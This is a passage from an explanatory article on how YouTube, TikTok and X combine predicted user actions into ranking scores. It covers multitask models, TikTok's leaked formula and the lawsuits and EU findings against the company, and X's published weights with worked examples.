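This corrects for regret, but length still matters. An hour-long video with four stars counts six times as much as a ten-minute video with five. A one-minute video that shows someone how to fix a tap and gets five stars adds one minute. A three-star video adds nothing, just like a one-star video.

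Most viewers don't rate most videos, so YouTube uses a model to predict the missing answers, as Facebook does with its worth-your-time survey. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the model's predictions against them. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but it only covers people who respond to surveys, and their tastes may differ from those of people who don't. Goodrow doesn't report the response rate or how accurate the predictions are.

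The ratings also help determine how much other signals count. On average, people are more satisfied with videos they like or share. But if someone shares everything, including videos they give one or two stars, YouTube gives that person's shares less weight.

The exact timing of the shift is unclear. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", as measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Yet Covington and colleagues wrote in a paper published that year that the score was generally a function of watch time. The paper may describe the system just before the change, or YouTube may have added satisfaction to a score still based mostly on watch time.

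YouTube doesn't always accept viewers' own ratings as the measure of a good recommendation. Goodrow writes that YouTube doesn't want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if a viewer would be very satisfied with it. For news and information, human evaluators judge videos on criteria such as the speaker's expertise and reputation, and YouTube uses models to extend their judgements to the rest of the site. It promotes authoritative news videos and demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

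Goodrow argues that this reduces engagement very little. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style content, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. He also says surveys found that borderline content satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. That may be true on average, but the viewer in the flat-Earth example is satisfied, and YouTube's judgement overrides theirs.

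### Separate predictions for engagement and satisfaction

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe the model that ranked suggestions for people already watching a video. It made several predictions at once, which they divided into engagement objectives, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction objectives, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. Most of the satisfaction objectives are also recorded actions, and one of them, the like, is an engagement signal on Instagram.

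The engineers fitted each prediction with the usual loss for its type. The system then combined the predictions by "weighted multiplication", using weights that people tuned by hand for the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues don't print the formula, but the usual version raises each prediction to a power and multiplies the results:

score(c) = p₁(c)^w₁ × p₂(c)^w₂ × … × pₖ(c)^wₖ

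Multiplying the predictions removes the advantage that a weighted sum gives to likeable posts when a viewer likes posts habitually. In the earlier example, photo A has a like probability of 0.10 and 20 expected seconds, and video B has 0.04 and 45 seconds. With both exponents at 1, A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.8. For a viewer who is twice as likely to like any post, the scores are 4.0 and 3.6, so the order stays the same. In the weighted sum, the same doubling moved A ahead of B.

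Predicting several actions with one network can cause problems when the actions have little to do with each other, because what helps one prediction may harm another. Zhao and colleagues addressed this with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks inside the larger one. For each task, a "gate" decides how much each expert contributes:

fᵏ(x) = Σᵢ gᵏᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

Here x is the shared description of the video, viewer and context, fᵢ is the output of expert i, and gᵏᵢ is that expert's share in task k. The shares for each task add up to 1. In practice, the satisfaction tasks tended to rely on a small subset of the experts.

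Live tests on YouTube measured engagement by time spent watching recommended videos, and satisfaction using people's survey ratings. The baseline was a smaller network in which all tasks shared the same lower layers. The table gives size as the number of multiplications needed to run the model.

| Model | Size | Engagement | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared layers | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
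| 4 experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| 8 experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

In the first row, enlarging the old network improved its predictions of the same actions, which was enough to raise surveyed satisfaction by 1.89% without any new type of signal. At equal size, the experts added about another 1.2 percentage points. Both metrics rose in every row, so Zhao and colleagues didn't have to choose between engagement and satisfaction in these tests. They don't say what they would have done if one had fallen, and they give no margins of error.

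### Correcting for position

The logs contain another distortion. People are more likely to click on videos near the top of a list, whatever the videos are. A model trained on these clicks learns partly that the old system placed a video high, and so places similar videos high again. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network, or "shallow tower", that sees the video's position and the type of device. Its output is added to that of the main network:

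log-odds of a click = u(video, viewer, context) + b(position, device)

Suppose similar videos get a click rate of 4% at the top of the list and 2% further down. The log-odds are −3.18 and −3.89. If position explains the whole difference, the side network learns a bonus of 0.71 for the top spot, and the main network gives the videos the same score in both places. When ranking new candidates, the system treats the position as missing, so no video gets the bonus.

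The side network raised engagement by 0.24% in live tests. Feeding the position directly into the main network lowered it by 0.07%, and training the main network to ignore position raised it by 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues call what remains after the correction "user utility", but it is better described as a click prediction without the effect of position, since clickbait would still score well on it. They report only engagement for this test, so we can't tell from it whether viewers were more satisfied.

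### Learning how to combine the predictions

YouTube continued to use a multitask model, and *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues, 2023) addressed how to keep such a model's training from breaking down. The next published change came in *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which used a second, much smaller model to combine the predictions in place of a formula. By then, YouTube was already tuning the formula's weights with Bayesian optimisation rather than setting them purely by hand.

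The new model takes the predicted behaviours as inputs, along with facts about the viewer and the video, such as demographics and topic. It assumes that a viewer reads a list from the top and at each video either clicks, leaves the list or moves on to the next one. The score of a video is:

score = [p_click / (p_click + p_leave)] × (R_click − R_leave)

The first factor is the chance that the viewer clicks on the video, given that they either click or leave at that point. R_click is the total satisfaction YouTube expects from the viewer from then on if they click, with later satisfaction discounted. R_leave is the same total if they leave the list. It isn't zero, because someone who ignores the suggestions next to a video may come back through the homepage or a search. Wu and colleagues use "lift" for R_click minus R_leave, the satisfaction that the click is expected to add.

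In this invented case, subtracting R_leave changes which video comes first:

| Video | p_click | p_leave | R_click | R_leave | Score | Score if R_leave were 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.06 | 0.02 | 14 | 10 | 0.75 × 4 = 3.0 | 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 17 | 10 | 0.50 × 7 = 3.5 | 0.50 × 17 = 8.5 |

A is better at getting a click, but most of the satisfaction that follows would have happened anyway. Wu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a single goal, sorting by this score gives the highest expected total.

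They tested the parts of the system in roughly week-long A/B experiments on YouTube, using a metric of "long-term cumulative user satisfaction".

| Change | Effect on the satisfaction metric | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple version of the learned function replaces the tuned formula | +0.21% | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Add the chance that the viewer leaves the list | +0.66% | 0.60 to 0.72 |
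| Set R_leave to zero | −0.46% | −0.49 to −0.43 |

The first gain is small and its interval nearly reaches zero, so learning the combination was not clearly much better than tuning a formula automatically. The larger improvement came from modeling more accurately how people use a list. The last row matches the invented case. With R_leave at zero, the satisfaction credited to suggestions on the watch page rose by 0.2% while the total for YouTube fell, so a team judged only on its own page would have kept the change.

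Wu and colleagues describe the main quantity their model learns to predict as "user satisfaction on watches". They define it by reference to a metric in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou et al., 2021), but don't say how much of it comes from survey answers. The training data consists of viewing histories from the past few days, so, as with Facebook's "long-term value", the evidence covers a much shorter period than the name suggests.

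In 2016, the ranking model was trained to predict watch time. In 2019, it was trained to predict separate actions, and people decided how to combine the predictions and used surveys to help judge the result. In the 2024 system, the small model is fitted by squared error to a measure of future satisfaction, which is close to the metric used to decide whether to keep a change. This removes some of the guesswork about weights, but any fault in the satisfaction measure affects both the model and the test of the model.

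Besides satisfaction, the system has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name. YouTube at first used fixed weights to combine them with the main objective. When engineers changed the model's architecture, one secondary objective shifted by 13.15%, although nobody had decided that it should count for more or less. YouTube then set a minimum correlation between the scores and each secondary objective, and let the system adjust the weights to meet it. With this method, the same architecture change moved the objective by only 1.46%. Engineers still tune the settings for these constraints in live experiments.

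## TikTok: a value formula serving retention and time spent

TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2017, opens on the For You feed, a stream of short videos that the system picks mostly by predicting what the user will watch. The best-known account of its scoring formula comes from a leaked internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which Ben Smith of The New York Times reported on in December 2021. In it, engineers in Beijing explained the recommendations to nontechnical colleagues. Gizmodo reported that a TikTok spokesperson confirmed the document was authentic. The Times didn't publish a copy, so outsiders know only the parts that Smith and the people he consulted quoted or described.

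### The 2021 equation

The engineers gave a simplified version of the formula:

score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will like, comment on or play the video, and E_playtime is how long the system expects them to watch. The Times didn't define the Vs, but Milli and colleagues treat them as ordinary weights, written w. If V stands for value, V_like is what a like is worth, but the equation doesn't specify to whom. Multiplying every V by ten would multiply every score by ten and leave the videos in the same order, so a V can't measure an amount of value to the viewer. Only the ratios between the Vs affect the feed. The company sets the Vs, and it could choose their ratios to match what viewers say in surveys, to lengthen visits or to sell more advertising, all without changing the form of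 the equation.

Smith reported that the engineers listed four goals: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. Carrigan (2021), in *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm*, quotes a summary from the newsletter Protocol saying that TikTok's "ultimate goal" was more daily active users, and that it pursued this goal by raising two measures, retention and the total time people spend each time they open the app.

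Retention and time spent track platform value closely, because more visits and longer visits let TikTok show more advertisements. They track user value less closely, since people also return out of habit and watch things they later regret. Longer visits give creators as a group a larger audience, but total time spent doesn't show how TikTok divides that audience among them.

None of the four predictions in the equation is about whether the user will return, so retention can affect the ranking only indirectly, through how TikTok chooses the Vs and which changes it keeps after A/B tests. The equation does include time spent, but per video instead of per visit. Suppose a viewer would watch one video for 40 seconds and then close the app, or watch another for 15 seconds and then go on to watch 20 more videos. The second video does more for TikTok's goal, even though its playtime is lower. YouTube's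 2024 model accounts for this by estimating what happens after each click, but TikTok's simplified equation has no equivalent.

Little is known about the training objective. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, said it gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. FlowingData (2021) quotes him calling the description "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He attributed the company's advantage to its huge amounts of data, its highly engaged users and their willingness to watch whatever the algorithm recommends.

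### What TikTok has told users

TikTok had published its own explanation the year before. According to Tech Brew (2020), the explanation listed finishing a video, sharing it and following its creator as strong signals, and the user's device, language and country as weak ones. Users could also long-press a video and tap "Not interested". TikTok showed a new video to a small group first, then to more people if that group responded well.

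The public list and the leaked equation treat viewing differently. The list treats finishing a video as a strong signal, so a viewer who finishes a 10-second video gives that signal and one who stops halfway through a 60-second video does not. If the equation counts playtime in seconds, however, its playtime term is three times as large for the second video, because the viewer watched 30 seconds of it.

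TikTok has also stated that it weights behaviours "based on their value to a user", a phrase that Milli and colleagues quote as an example of what they call value-faithfulness. They define this as how much more likely a person is to take an action on the item they value more than on the item they value less, where value means their judgement on reflection. In their model, if creators don't try to game the signals, the weights that best serve the user are proportional to:

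value-faithfulness of the action / variance of the error in predicting it

Suppose the predicted chance of a like is 0.04 higher for the better of two videos, with a variance of 0.0004, and the predicted chance of a comment is 0.02 higher, with a variance of 0.0001. Dividing each difference by its variance gives 100 for likes and 200 for comments, so comments should count twice as much as likes, even though the difference between the videos is larger for likes. So even weights chosen purely for the user's benefit don't measure what each action is worth to the user. To calculate those weights, TikTok would need to know which of two videos people value more on reflection, and it can't learn that from predictions of likes, comments and viewing.

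In 2026 TikTok put more emphasis on user control. That November, a spokesperson said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", a claim that European regulators dispute.

### Internal documents in the state lawsuits

Lawsuits by US states have made more of TikTok's internal material public. The NPR report *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes an investigation by 14 state attorneys general that lasted over two years and ended in lawsuits. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky's attorney general's office accidentally revealed passages it was supposed to black out, and reporters saw the complaint before a state judge sealed it. Other states, including Hawai‘i and Massachusetts, have also released material. Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025) quotes many internal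 documents, and the law firm Hunton summarised the Massachusetts complaint.

These complaints mix TikTok's words with the states' interpretations. The table separates them for four claims about what the company wanted from its feeds.

| State | From TikTok's documents | What the state alleges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawai‘i | Advertising "encourages optimization for time spent in the app" | TikTok strictly limits any change, including safety changes, that could reduce time spent |
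| Hawai‘i | "Live Recommendation algorithm prefers feeds with gifts" | TikTok put revenue from livestreams ahead of safety |
| Kentucky | People form a habit after 260 videos | An average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes |
| Massachusetts | Teenagers have the highest "Life Time Value" | TikTok's metrics prioritise children's engagement |

The first quotation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a general comment on the advertising business and not from an instruction to engineers. The same document describes that business as giving companies reasons to grow at their users' expense. Hawai‘i's allegation about safety changes is more important. If true, it would give time spent the same role that social interactions had at Facebook when Zuckerberg refused fixes that reduced them. The state makes this allegation in its own words, without a quotation.

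Boise State Public Radio (2024), carrying NPR's coverage of Kentucky's documents, reported that TikTok tested a screen-time tool for teenagers and found that daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107, or about 1.4%. One employee wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." This shows what that employee thought the tool was for. Although it doesn't show how TikTok ranks videos, it is consistent with the goals in the 2021 document.

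Kentucky calculated the 35-minute figure itself. Watching 260 videos in 35 minutes would mean spending about eight seconds on each, and at 30 seconds each they would take over two hours. TikTok also used its number to describe forming a habit, and the state added the word "addicted".

Viewers of TikTok livestreams can buy virtual gifts and send them to the streamer, and TikTok keeps half of the net revenue. A gift is therefore an unusual engagement signal, because it both shows interest and earns the company money. Employees wrote in one document that favoring streams with gifts encouraged sexual content, and in another that such content did well on most business metrics. The For You equation has no term for gifts, so these comments apply to the livestream recommendations.

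In business, "Life Time Value" normally means the revenue a company expects from a customer over the whole relationship, so here it measures what the viewer is worth to TikTok rather than the value the viewer receives.

The Kentucky documents also describe an adjustment that had little to do with viewers' predicted actions. An internal report noted "a high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the main feed, and TikTok changed the algorithm to show more people it considered beautiful. The state alleges that this promoted a narrow beauty norm that could harm young users. TikTok may have expected the change to increase viewing, but the published quotations don't show why it made the change.

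Legal Reader reported that TikTok said the Kentucky complaint used misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. TikTok has also argued that Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for what users post, protects it from such suits. The objection about context has some merit, because states choose which sentences to quote and the public can rarely read the rest. The objection that the documents are outdated is weaker unless TikTok's goals have since changed, which it could show by publishing its current goals.

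TikTok settled Alabama's lawsuit for at least $100 million on September 25, 2026, three days before the start of a trial that was supposed to give the public a rare look inside the company. Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026) reports that at least 27 other states and Washington, DC, have brought similar suits, and that TikTok has now settled every case that courts had selected for trial. The terms include a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in Alabama and a feed without personalisation. Digital Trends' *TikTok agrees to daily usage limits for teens* (2026) lists this feed as the default, while CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* describes it as an option. The difference matters because many teenagers will probably never change the setting.

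### The European Commission's case

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first set, announced on February 6 in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission argued that these features put people into "autopilot mode" and asked TikTok to change the basic design of the service. Its suggestions included screen-time breaks and an adapted recommender, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The second set, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

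The third set, of November 6, is about the For You feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to "rabbit holes", in which each interaction with videos about sadness, isolation or body image brings more of them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the Commission's provisional view that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly, as Article 34 of the Act requires, nor took effective measures against it, as Article 35 requires.

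Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that, in the Commission's view, the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices to see less of something. This can happen in a weighted sum. In an invented example, a user has tapped "Not interested" on several weight-loss videos but still tends to watch them when they appear. The system predicts 45 seconds of viewing for the next weight-loss video and 15 seconds for a cooking video. At 0.004 points per second, the weight-loss video scores 0.18 and the cooking video 0.06. If the taps subtract 0.10 from the weight-loss video's score, it still ranks higher, at 0.08. When the user watches it, the system logs the viewing as further evidence of interest.

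The Commission suggests relying more on explicit preferences and disabling viewing time as a signal. In the 2021 equation, the simplest way to do the latter would be to set V_playtime to zero. That might change less than expected, because the models could still use a person's viewing history to predict likes and comments. And if TikTok continued to keep changes that made visits longer, its engineers would tend to settle on the remaining weights that lengthened visits most.

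The evidence is hard to assess from outside. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that "Not interested" stopped working after a while. Officials keep the testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and one said the tests hadn't required the exact algorithm. "Greater weight" may therefore describe the effect on the feed rather than a coefficient read from the code. Viewing time could dominate because every video produces some, while few people tap "Not interested".

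Martin also cites Bloomberg's account of an internal TikTok review. TikTok had introduced changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users, or millions of people. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022.

TikTok rejected the November findings. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. None of the three sets of findings is final. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it rules. A fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

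### The American feed since January 2026

The TikTok USDS Joint Venture now operates TikTok in the United States, after a January 2026 deal changed the ownership of the American business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes an academic who calls the American version "almost a complete fork", meaning a copy of the software that its new owners develop separately. A fork starts with the original's formula and weights, but its owners can change both.

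The public doesn't know whether they have. Retraining the models on American data would change the predictions (the Ps and E in the 2021 equation) but not the Vs, which someone would have to reset. The joint venture could also keep every V and judge changes by a different metric, which would alter the feed more slowly. The 2021 document predates the deal by four years, and the Commission's case concerns the service in Europe, so neither can show what the American feed now ranks for.

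## X: published weights and what they mean

X, formerly Twitter, is the only large platform that has published its ranking weights. Outsiders can only guess at TikTok's, for example. X published one set in spring 2023 and another in August 2026, each for a different ranking system.

### The 2023 weights

Twitter released its recommendation code on March 31, 2023, without the weights. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code, found placeholders of 0.0 in their place. Twitter put the actual weights in a documentation file in a separate code repository. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that companies keep weights apart from code because the weights change more often. He considered the documentation file the most important part of the release.

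Twitter soon changed the file. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes the first version, in which a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author responded to 75 times as much. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a visit to the author's profile and 13.5 for a reply. A report had a weight of about −369.

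The weight on replies had therefore halved. Replies can't have become twice as common in so short a time, so Twitter either changed its mind about them or corrected an error in the file. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) still gives the old figure of 27 retweets per reply, but in the revised file a reply is worth 27 likes.

Twitter's documentation described two steps in choosing the weights. At first, engineers set them so that each action contributed about equally to the average score. Later they adjusted the weights from time to time to improve platform metrics. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party guide, gives a similar account, in which common actions got low weights that Twitter then tuned to its business goals. The first step amounts to:

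wₖ = C / p̄ₖ

Here p̄ₖ is the average predicted probability of action k, and C is the same for every action. Suppose people like 2% of the posts they see and reply to 0.1%. Weights of 0.5 on likes and 10 on replies would make both terms average 0.01. If Twitter had stopped at this step, we could infer from the revised weights of 0.5 and 13.5 only that likes were 27 times as common as replies.

This rule treats all the likes on the service as worth the same in total as all the replies. If Twitter made the like button smaller and people used it half as often, the rule would double the weight on a like, even though the posts would be worth as much to readers as before. The second step adjusts the weights to improve metrics that Twitter didn't name. Each published weight combines the effects of both steps, and nobody can separate them using the file alone. Neither step starts from a definition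 of value, whereas the 2021 study by Milli, Belli and Hardt did.

Narayanan liked two things about the formula. It gave a high weight to negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want. It also seemed to leave out dwelling, which means pausing on a post while scrolling. He argued that a feed that predicts such passive behaviour will promote trashy content that people can't help looking at, even if they would never retweet it.

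The file soon stopped being a complete guide. X later re-released the older code, and Social Media Today reported that the accompanying documentation still gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author engages with. But *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) counts 13 predictions in that repository, including dwelling. The audit also found a switch, off by default, that multiplies each weight by 1 + b, where b is a random number that depends on the user and the day. The switch is probably meant to help engineers learn what the weights do by comparing how people behave under slightly different formulas.

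### The system X released in 2026

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised on January 10, 2026 to publish a new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks. The first release came on January 20, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026). Larger releases followed on May 15 and in August.

The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Musk's AI company xAI adapted it from its language model Grok-1. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation that came with the May code, Phoenix takes in the candidate posts and a user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate, it predicts the probability that the user will take each of a list of actions, including like, reply, repost, follow, mute, block and report. A separate component, the Weighted Scorer, combines these probabilities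 in the usual weighted sum.

The documentation calls this sum a "final relevance score", although xAI points out that the model makes no single prediction of relevance. xAI also claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The claim about features concerns the model's inputs. Engineers used to choose which facts about a post and its author to give the network, and the transformer now learns from the sequence of actions, but people still decide how much a reply counts compared with a like.

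X's 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, as Narayanan described at the time, so the change is in how X makes the predictions. Engadget quotes Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, who said instead that the 2023 version ranked posts by how many likes and shares they had received, while the new one uses Grok's prediction of how likely a user is to like or share them.

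When Phoenix scores a post, it can use information about the viewer but not about the other candidates, so the score doesn't depend on which posts are in the same batch. This makes scores easier to interpret and lets X reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, reports that X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and that a user who refreshes within that time may get posts from the stored set.

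### The weights of August 2026

X withheld the weights in January "for security reasons". In May the formula was readable, but according to *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, X had left out the module containing the weights. The August release included them. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that this release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger.

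These are the main weights, as *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copied them from X's file:

| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
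| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Social Media Today, citing a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, gives the same weights for the main actions but rounds the negative ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also gives the same weights for likes, replies, copied links and reports. It puts the total number of predictions at about 60, compared with 20 in the copied list.

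Likes and reposts have the same weights as in the revised 2023 file, so the two sets are easy to compare. The weight of a reply has fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, and the weight of a report from about 738 times to 468. Visits to an author's profile now add nothing. In 2023 they had a weight of 12, but only if they led to further engagement.

Research that relies on the 2023 file can therefore describe a formula that X no longer uses. Li and Gao simulated how posts spread using the file's weights for replies, retweets and likes. The file had no weight for quotes, so they set it at 2. Replies count almost seven times as much as quotes in their simulation, but the August weights for the two are equal.

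X has also started to count viewing time, the kind of passive signal that Narayanan was glad not to see in 2023. The weight is 0.004 per second, so a predicted viewing time of 12.5 seconds adds 0.05 to the score, as much as a 10% chance of a like. X gives no weight to the separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the user will dwell.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

Soon after the August release, people on X divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. This was wrong, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the code now has a long comment explaining why.

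The weights multiply predictions about one viewer. The formula doesn't include the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so a report doesn't take 234 points off a post, and 468 likes don't give those points back. Reports may still affect the feed in other ways, because X can train its models on them or its moderators can act on them. An organised campaign of reports might therefore hurt a post, but the weight of −234 can't be used to calculate the damage.

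It is easy to misread the weights as applying to counts of actions. *X published the real rules of reach* warns at the start that the algorithm predicts actions rather than counting them, but later says that one report "outweighs a big pile of likes".

According to the comment in the code, the weights reflect not only how much X values an action but also how often people take it. Reports are so rare that with a small weight they would have no visible effect on the ranking. Suppose the average predicted probability is 1% for a like and 0.001% for a report. The like term then averages 0.005 and the report term −0.00234. The report weight is 468 times as large as the like weight, but the report term changes the average score by less than half as much.

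Social Media Today noticed that muting an author counts for almost twice as much as blocking one. Blocking is more drastic, so the weights make little sense as a scale of how serious each action is. Frequency may also explain this difference, if X's users block more often than they mute, but X hasn't published the frequencies, so this is a guess.

The number 468 is still the rate at which the formula trades one prediction for another, like the rates between likes and seconds of viewing in the earlier example of a photo and a video. If a viewer is 0.01 percentage points more likely to report one post than another, the first post's like probability must be 4.68 percentage points higher to make up for it. X's engineers chose a large weight because reports are rare, but the feed applies this rate regardless of their reason. We can't infer that X considers a report 468 times as bad as a like is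 good, because an unknown part of the ratio compensates for rarity.

### An example with three signals

This example compares two posts that X might show to the same viewer, counting only likes, replies and reports. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are those of August 2026.

| | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
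| Like (0.5) | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Reply (5) | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.150 |
| Report (−234) | 0.00001 | −0.002 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| Score | | 0.058 | | 0.113 |

The viewer is five times as likely to like post A and 20 times as likely to report post B, yet B scores almost twice as high. Nearly all of its score comes from the 3% chance of a reply. The formula would give the same 0.15 points for a friendly answer and for an insult. (The weight is higher, at 20, when the post is an original one by someone who follows the viewer and whom the viewer follows back.)

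With the revised 2023 weights and the same probabilities, A would score 0.073 and B 0.341. B's lead would be much larger, because replies counted for more.

B would score the same as A if its report probability rose from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,300. X's ranking therefore depends on accurate predictions of a very rare event. If the model overestimated every report probability by a factor of 2.5, B would fall below A even though the viewer's real chance of reporting it was unchanged.

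The terms missing from the example could also change the result. If the viewer would spend 14 seconds longer on A than on B, the viewing-time term would add 0.056 more to A's score than to B's, putting A narrowly ahead. The three best-known weights are therefore not enough to predict which post X will put first.

### What happens after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments that X makes to the weighted sum. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, so the post ranks below every post with a positive sum. Post A's negative terms would outweigh its positive ones at a report probability of about 1 in 3,900.

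X may then lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place. This gives new authors a chance to be seen that they wouldn't get from predicted engagement alone.

The third adjustment reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author. The published multipliers fit the formula:

m(n) = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The author's first post (n = 1) keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and later ones approach 25%. If B were its author's third post, its score would drop from 0.113 to 0.050, below A's 0.058.

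Fourth, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. With this discount alone, B would score 0.085 and still rank ahead of A. Finally, X picks posts for both variety and score, using a setting that controls the balance between them.

The system selects 50 posts, removes those that fail its visibility checks and shows about 35. It can also move posts so that advertisements appear only next to suitable content. These steps make it hard to tell from the weights how far a post will spread. Narayanan made this point in 2023 about paying subscribers, whose posts got a score two to four times as high. He wrote that their reach might have grown by a smaller or larger factor, and that only Twitter could know, if it had tested this.

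### What researchers criticised, and what X still withholds

The main complaint about Twitter's 2023 code release was that nobody could run the system. Twitter had withheld its trained models and the data behind them, and Narayanan accepted that releasing them would violate users' privacy. He said data matters more than code, because models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm. Brigadir and Boykis, who wrote *Awesome Twitter Algo*, an annotated guide to the release, found only seven configuration files and no history of code changes. Much of the code that enforces Twitter's content rules was also missing.

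In Engadget's article on the January 2026 release, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency, because outsiders couldn't use it for an audit. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data might remain biased whatever the rest of the code did. Lazzaroni, who simulates social platforms to test other ways of ranking, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model.

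xAI went some way towards answering Lazzaroni in May by releasing a small trained version of Phoenix. It has two transformer layers, and people can run it on their own computers. They can use it to see how the parts fit together, but it isn't the model that ranks posts on X. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research, in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, written before the August release, doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts was still unclear.

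The August release addressed the complaint about missing weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people could now run some systems, including the ranker, outside the company. X also began letting frequent posters download a file showing whether it had applied any labels to their account or posts. Commenters on Slashdot objected that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Even if it does, X can change the published weights at any time, and some users may get different ones as part of an experiment.

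The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group, recommends that platforms disclose both the weights in their recommender systems and the metrics they use to measure long-term user value. X has published weights, but not the metric it used to decide that a reply should get 5 points instead of 13.5, or the results of the tests behind that choice. X sometimes places a survey in the 12th position in the feed. The copied list of 20 weights has none for a predicted survey answer, but it covers only about a third of the predictions, so the formula might still include one. Survey answers could also affect the ranking indirectly if X uses them to choose the weights or judge its tests.

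## Estimating value from one trusted signal: the Twitter study of 2021

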